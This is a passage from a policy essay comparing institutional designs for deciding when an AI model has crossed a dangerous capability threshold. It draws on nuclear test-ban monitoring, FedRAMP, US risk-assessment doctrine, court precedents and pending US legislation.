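Delegation does not always fail. Commercial flying is very safe, and the FAA has relied on manufacturers' employees for decades. Congress kept the system after the crashes, but in 2020 it barred the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until the agency had checked the assumptions about human behaviour behind them. Because the FAA had signed the formal certificate under a documented process, investigators could work out which office had known what, and when. Nobody could do the same for the American restrictions on AI models in June 2026, for which officials published no criteria.

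### Splitting the test from the ruling

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 separates measurement from judgment more strictly than most regimes. Its monitoring network, planned at 337 stations and laboratories, detects shocks in the ground, the oceans and the atmosphere and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. A data centre in Vienna combines the signals, locates each event and filters out those that look natural. For example, an underground explosion usually produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake with equally strong deep waves. But the treaty's protocol leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to the member states.

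Under this arrangement, a technical body doesn't have to accuse a government of breaking a treaty, and each state can add its own intelligence to the shared data. The data leave little to argue about when an explosion is large, but small ones are harder to judge. In 2012, the Swedish physicist Lars-Erik De Geer argued from radioactive traces found in East Asia that North Korea had carried out a small test in 2010. Seismologists later disagreed about whether a slight tremor near the test site was an explosion or an earthquake. The equivalent in AI would be a disagreement about a model close to the threshold when everyone has the same scores.

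An international AI institute could work similarly, by testing each model once and giving every member government the results. The governments could then reach different verdicts without repeating the test. The main obstacle is access, because a developer can keep a model on its own servers, whereas an explosion sends shock waves across borders whether or not the country responsible cooperates. The treaty would give inspectors access to suspicious sites, but it has never entered into force.

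FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, separates testing from decision-making within one country. An accredited outside assessor tests a service against a list of security requirements. According to ExecutiveGov's *FedRAMP Updates Readiness Assessment Report Guide, Templates for 3PAOs*, the assessor also documents the service's technical, operational and management capabilities and attests that it is ready for authorization. A senior official at a federal agency then decides whether to use the service and formally accepts the remaining risk. A second agency can reuse the same assessment but makes its own decision, since it may hold more sensitive data. This closely matches Jeffrey's advice that scientists should report the evidence and let each user choose how cautious to be.

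The cloud provider usually hires and pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to please the provider. The process was also so slow that a backlog built up. But FedRAMP (2025) says it has cleared the backlog, cut the final review to under 30 days and begun to automate the checks.

The comparison with AI is also limited by who bears the risk. An official who accepts the risk of a cloud service mostly risks the agency's own data and operations, but if an AI model helps someone build a biological weapon, the victims could be anywhere. No single agency can accept that risk on their behalf unless a legislature has authorized it to.

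### The 1983 report on assessing and managing risk

American regulators have tried to separate science from policy for decades. In 1983, after years of dispute over chemicals that might cause cancer, a committee of the US National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Assessors ask whether a substance causes harm, how the harm grows with the dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and what overall risk follows. Managers decide what to do about that risk, taking account of costs, law and politics. The committee recommended that agencies keep the two tasks clearly distinct and publish a written assessment before deciding whether to regulate.

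The committee acknowledged that policy enters into assessment, because assessors often have to choose between inferences that the data support equally well, for example when deciding whether to count benign tumours as a sign of cancer risk. Such choices can greatly change the risk estimate. Suppose 10% of rats develop tumours at a dose 1,000 times higher than people receive. If the risk is proportional to the dose, people face a risk of one in 10,000. If it is proportional to the square of the dose, they face a risk of one in 10 million. One experiment at the high dose can't show which relationship is right, so an assessor who picks the first does so partly out of caution.

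The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy". It proposed that agencies make them in advance, in written guidelines that apply to every chemical, so that assessors could not adjust them to suit a particular case. Similar guidelines could specify how AI testers should count refusals and cheating.

The committee advised against moving risk assessment into a separate organisation. It worried that assessors cut off from the people who use their work would communicate with them poorly and might answer the wrong questions. It wanted assessment kept distinct from regulatory decisions but within the same organisation, which weakens the report as support for dividing AI testing and ruling between two bodies. However, the committee was writing about agencies that already had legal powers and did not make the chemicals they assessed. In AI, the usual alternative to an outside tester is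 the company that built the model, so independence matters more.

### What courts review

A future licensing law would almost certainly let developers challenge a determination in court. Three US Supreme Court decisions indicate how judges would divide the question.

In the Benzene case of 1980 (*Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that cut workers' permitted exposure to benzene from ten parts per million to one. A plurality of four justices held that the regulator first had to find that existing exposure posed a significant risk. They said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-1,000 chance of death from breathing petrol vapour significant. They left the regulator to decide in the first instance what counts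 as significant between such extremes, and accepted that it would do so largely on policy grounds. But it needed substantial evidence that the risk was as large as it said. In 1987, the regulator produced a numerical estimate of the risk and adopted the same limit of one part per million.

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule that told licensing boards to assume permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment. Nobody could verify this prediction over the centuries involved. The Court held that judges should generally be "at their most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise at the frontiers of science. This deference was conditional, since the Court also checked that the Commission had considered and disclosed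 the uncertainties.

For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. The decision did not end deference to agencies on facts or policy. Congress can also still expressly give an agency discretion, for example by using a word such as "appropriate". Judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly.

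Suppose Congress required a licence for any model that poses "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". Under *Loper Bright*, judges would decide whether "catastrophic harm" includes, say, a purely financial loss. Under *Baltimore Gas*, they would probably defer to the agency's well-explained prediction that the model could help attackers cause such harm. If they read the new law as the Benzene plurality read its statute, they would require evidence that the risk exists but largely let the agency decide whether it is significant. This division is close to the view that a determination is a chain, although the justices were interpreting particular statutes without a general theory of measurement in mind.

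A developer could expect much less from a court today, because Executive Order 14409 gives developers no enforceable rights. If Congress wants an agency to decide what counts as a dangerous capability, it would be wise to say so explicitly, because after *Loper Bright* an agency can no longer rely on vague wording to win that power in court.

### Six candidates

The table compares the bodies that could determine whether an AI system has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. Its entries for the security agency and the testing institute describe mainly the American ones.

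| Candidate | Access | Skill | Independence | Speed | Secrecy | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete, including during training | Knows the model best | None from its own commercial interest | Days to weeks | Protects its own secrets, lacks government intelligence | To its board, and to some states for following its framework |
| Private auditor | Whatever the contract or law grants | Varies by firm | Weak if the developer chooses and pays it | Weeks to months | Few cleared staff | Through its contract, or a licence if a law creates one |
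| Testing institute | Voluntary | High, with small staffs | Good from developers, weaker from ministers | Weeks | Can work with cleared agencies | To ministers, for its tests only |
| Security agency | Voluntary under the present order | High in cyber | Good from developers, but it has its own uses for the models | Up to the agency | Best of the six | Weak in public |
| Licensing regulator | Could be compulsory | It would have to recruit | Can have legal protection, though industry may influence it | Slow | Needs a secure branch | Reasons, appeals and courts |
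| Expert panel | Through whoever convenes it | Broad | Depends on members' ties | Slow, because members work part-time | Difficult with outside members | Published reasoning, but no one to dismiss |

Only developers can test a model continuously during training, so every arrangement depends on them for some of the evidence. They also bear most of the harm from a false alarm and little of the harm from a miss.

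The NSA can compare a model's attacks with foreign hackers' attacks that only it knows about. But it uses software flaws for espionage, so a model that finds new ones is useful to the agency as well as dangerous. The agency might still judge such a model fairly, but this conflict of interest is a good reason for another body to see the test results.

A public tester such as CAISI can be independent of the companies and still depend heavily on politicians. Transformer describes CAISI's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington, but CAISI had only about $15 million in funding this year, and the UK's AI Security Institute has more than three times as many staff. In April, the White House removed CAISI's head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly out of hostility to Anthropic.

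Regulators tend to be slow. The US drug regulator aims to complete an ordinary review of a new medicine in about ten months. OpenAI went from its first model at the High level in cyber capability to its first at the Critical level in seven months, so a ten-month review might end after the developer had replaced the model. Expert panels are usually even slower, and are better suited to setting thresholds than to ruling on each launch.

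The three positions weigh these qualities differently. If a crossing is a measurement, access and skill matter most, and a government could accept a result from any of several accredited laboratories. The legislature would be accountable for the threshold. If a crossing is a judgment, accountability matters most. A licensing regulator is the strongest candidate despite its slowness, because it can demand evidence, it has to give reasons, and courts can overturn its decisions.

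If a crossing is a chain, the candidate institutions can divide the work. A testing institute could run the evaluations, using threat information from a security agency, and a regulator could rule on whether a crossing has occurred. An expert panel could review the thresholds once a year. To deal with the delay, the regulator could impose a temporary restriction based on preliminary evidence. The restriction would expire unless the regulator published a reasoned decision within, say, 60 days. This arrangement seems to fit the evidence so far best, though it needs more staff and laws than the United States currently has.

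### The proposals in Washington

In October 2026, Mingyan (Iris) Liu argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* that Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA Director too much authority. On her reading, the Director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. She proposes that research centres funded by the federal government assess the models, while agencies with security clearance keep the final decision, as in FedRAMP. The centres she names include MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money.

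The centres Liu names depend on the government. The NSA sponsors one of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. The proposal would also let the Director both set the threshold and rule on the model, with an assessor in between. The assessor would usefully make it harder to misreport a score, but could do little about a badly chosen threshold. Liu's separate proposal for NIST to publish the criteria for "trusted partners", who get early access to covered models, would do more for openness, though it concerns who receives a model and not whether the model is dangerous.

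*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes the case for the government benchmark. Written by a staff member at New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, it appeared in Just Security two days after the president signed the order. The article argues that cyber capability is "relatively objective" because a model either exploits an existing flaw or does not, whereas tests for biological weapons are much more contested. It concludes that the order lays a sound foundation for mandatory review, and that the order's main fault is leaving participation voluntary.

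This is right about a single flaw, since a second laboratory can rerun the attack and see whether it works. But no serious threshold consists of a single flaw, and officials still have to decide how many systems a model must break into, how well defended they must be and how much human help is allowed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen says the order's hardest provision to carry out is the definition of a covered frontier model. The article's contrast between cyber and biology is more persuasive, and suggests that the two need different institutions. Laboratories could soon report many cyber crossings under fixed rules, while biological ones would still need an accountable body to weigh indirect evidence.

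Members of Congress have proposed several arrangements, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed another in a letter that CNA reported in May. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, would give CAISI a basis in law and $100 million a year (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). It would also require developers to hire licensed auditors every six months (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Its safety provisions moved into the FRONTIER Act, which Saxena (2026) dates to 23 July in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The FRONTIER Act would create emergency powers (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). A bill introduced in November would make NSA reviews compulsory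 (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

| Proposal | Who examines the model or developer | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Federally funded research centres | Cleared agencies | Designation under the voluntary order |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Developer, with licensed auditors checking compliance | Developer, overseen by CAISI | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
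| FRONTIER Act | Developer, with independent verification organisations | Commerce Secretary in an emergency | Suspension or restriction of the model |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | NSA | Deployment generally depends on following its recommendations |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Government reviewers, under requirements led by CAISI | A new enforcement office in the Commerce Department | No government contracts for companies that fail |

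The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days for each review, which could be extended by another 30. If the agency misses its deadline, the developer may deploy the model. This default favours release when evidence is missing. It protects developers from delays at an understaffed agency, but it could also allow the release of a dangerous model that nobody had finished testing. Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of the sponsors, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. This is a fair objection to relying on private auditors alone, but Liu's research centres already have cleared facilities.

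The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, leaves routine assessment to developers and reserves official judgment for emergencies. If the Commerce Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary could stop a developer from building a model, releasing it or using it internally. A court would probably review such an order as a judgment, because the phrase describes a danger and not a test score. But an order issued once a risk is imminent may come too late, especially for a model whose weights are public.

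Other proposals would strengthen or move CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its current role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and commission a study on moving it out of NIST, according to Transformer. The earlier draft would have moved it elsewhere in the Commerce Department and had it license auditors. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State instead, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. In the Senate, the Future of AI Innovation Act would also give the centre a legal basis (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*).

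A legal basis would make it harder for an administration to sideline CAISI, but its findings would still not be binding. If lawmakers also made it a licensing body, it could block launches but could become less useful as a tester. Developers now share models with it voluntarily and can discuss weaknesses frankly. They would probably be more guarded with an agency that could block a launch, although compulsory access would offset some of that loss. Americans for Responsible Innovation would avoid this problem by having CAISI lead on the requirements and another office enforce them.

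It is too early to say which design will win. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, so far without her Republican co-author's agreement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The president's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from its creation in October to recommend a role for the federal government (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*).

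### Who answers for a mistake

Critics of splitting the decision between testers and officials can argue that it lets each body blame the other. Suppose officials clear a model that later helps attackers shut down a power grid. The testers say they only reported a score, and the officials say they relied on the testers. Something like this happened with the 737 MAX, where the FAA signed the certificate but Boeing's employees understood the software.

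Written records can prevent much of this. The tester could sign for the score, its uncertainty and a list of what it did not test, and the deciding body for the threshold, the decision rule and its reasons. After an attack, investigators could rerun the test. The tester is at fault if the score was wrong; otherwise, the fault lies with the threshold or with the decision to clear the model despite its score. A single body that did everything could also avoid blame by pointing to a test it had designed itself.

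This works less well for questions that neither body asked. A tester can hardly list a danger nobody imagined, and officials can't weigh it. The law would therefore need to make one body, preferably the one that rules, responsible for finding gaps, and let it order further tests. Choices that fall between scoring and ruling, such as the baseline and the elicitation budget, also need a named owner, or each body will assume the other has made them.

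Another objection is that calling a judgment a measurement hides who is responsible. If officials announce that a model is dangerous because of its benchmark score, nobody appears to have decided that the benchmark was a good guide to danger or that the threshold was right. Secrecy makes this worse because outsiders can't see either decision.

The objection is strong against the American order as it stands, but it doesn't apply to every measured threshold. British drivers know that Parliament passed the Act containing the figure of 35 and that officials introduced the figure of 40. Anyone who thinks either figure is wrong knows whom to lobby, so using a breath machine doesn't obscure who is responsible. The government could be equally open about an AI benchmark if it published the threshold, the reasons for it and the name of the official who chose it.

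Calling a measurement a judgment can also hide responsibility, because an official can claim to have weighed all the evidence while ignoring a clear test result. A rule could guard against both mistakes by requiring the deciding body to state before the test which scores would normally lead to each verdict, and to explain any departure afterwards. The body could still overrule the test, and the public could see how often it did.
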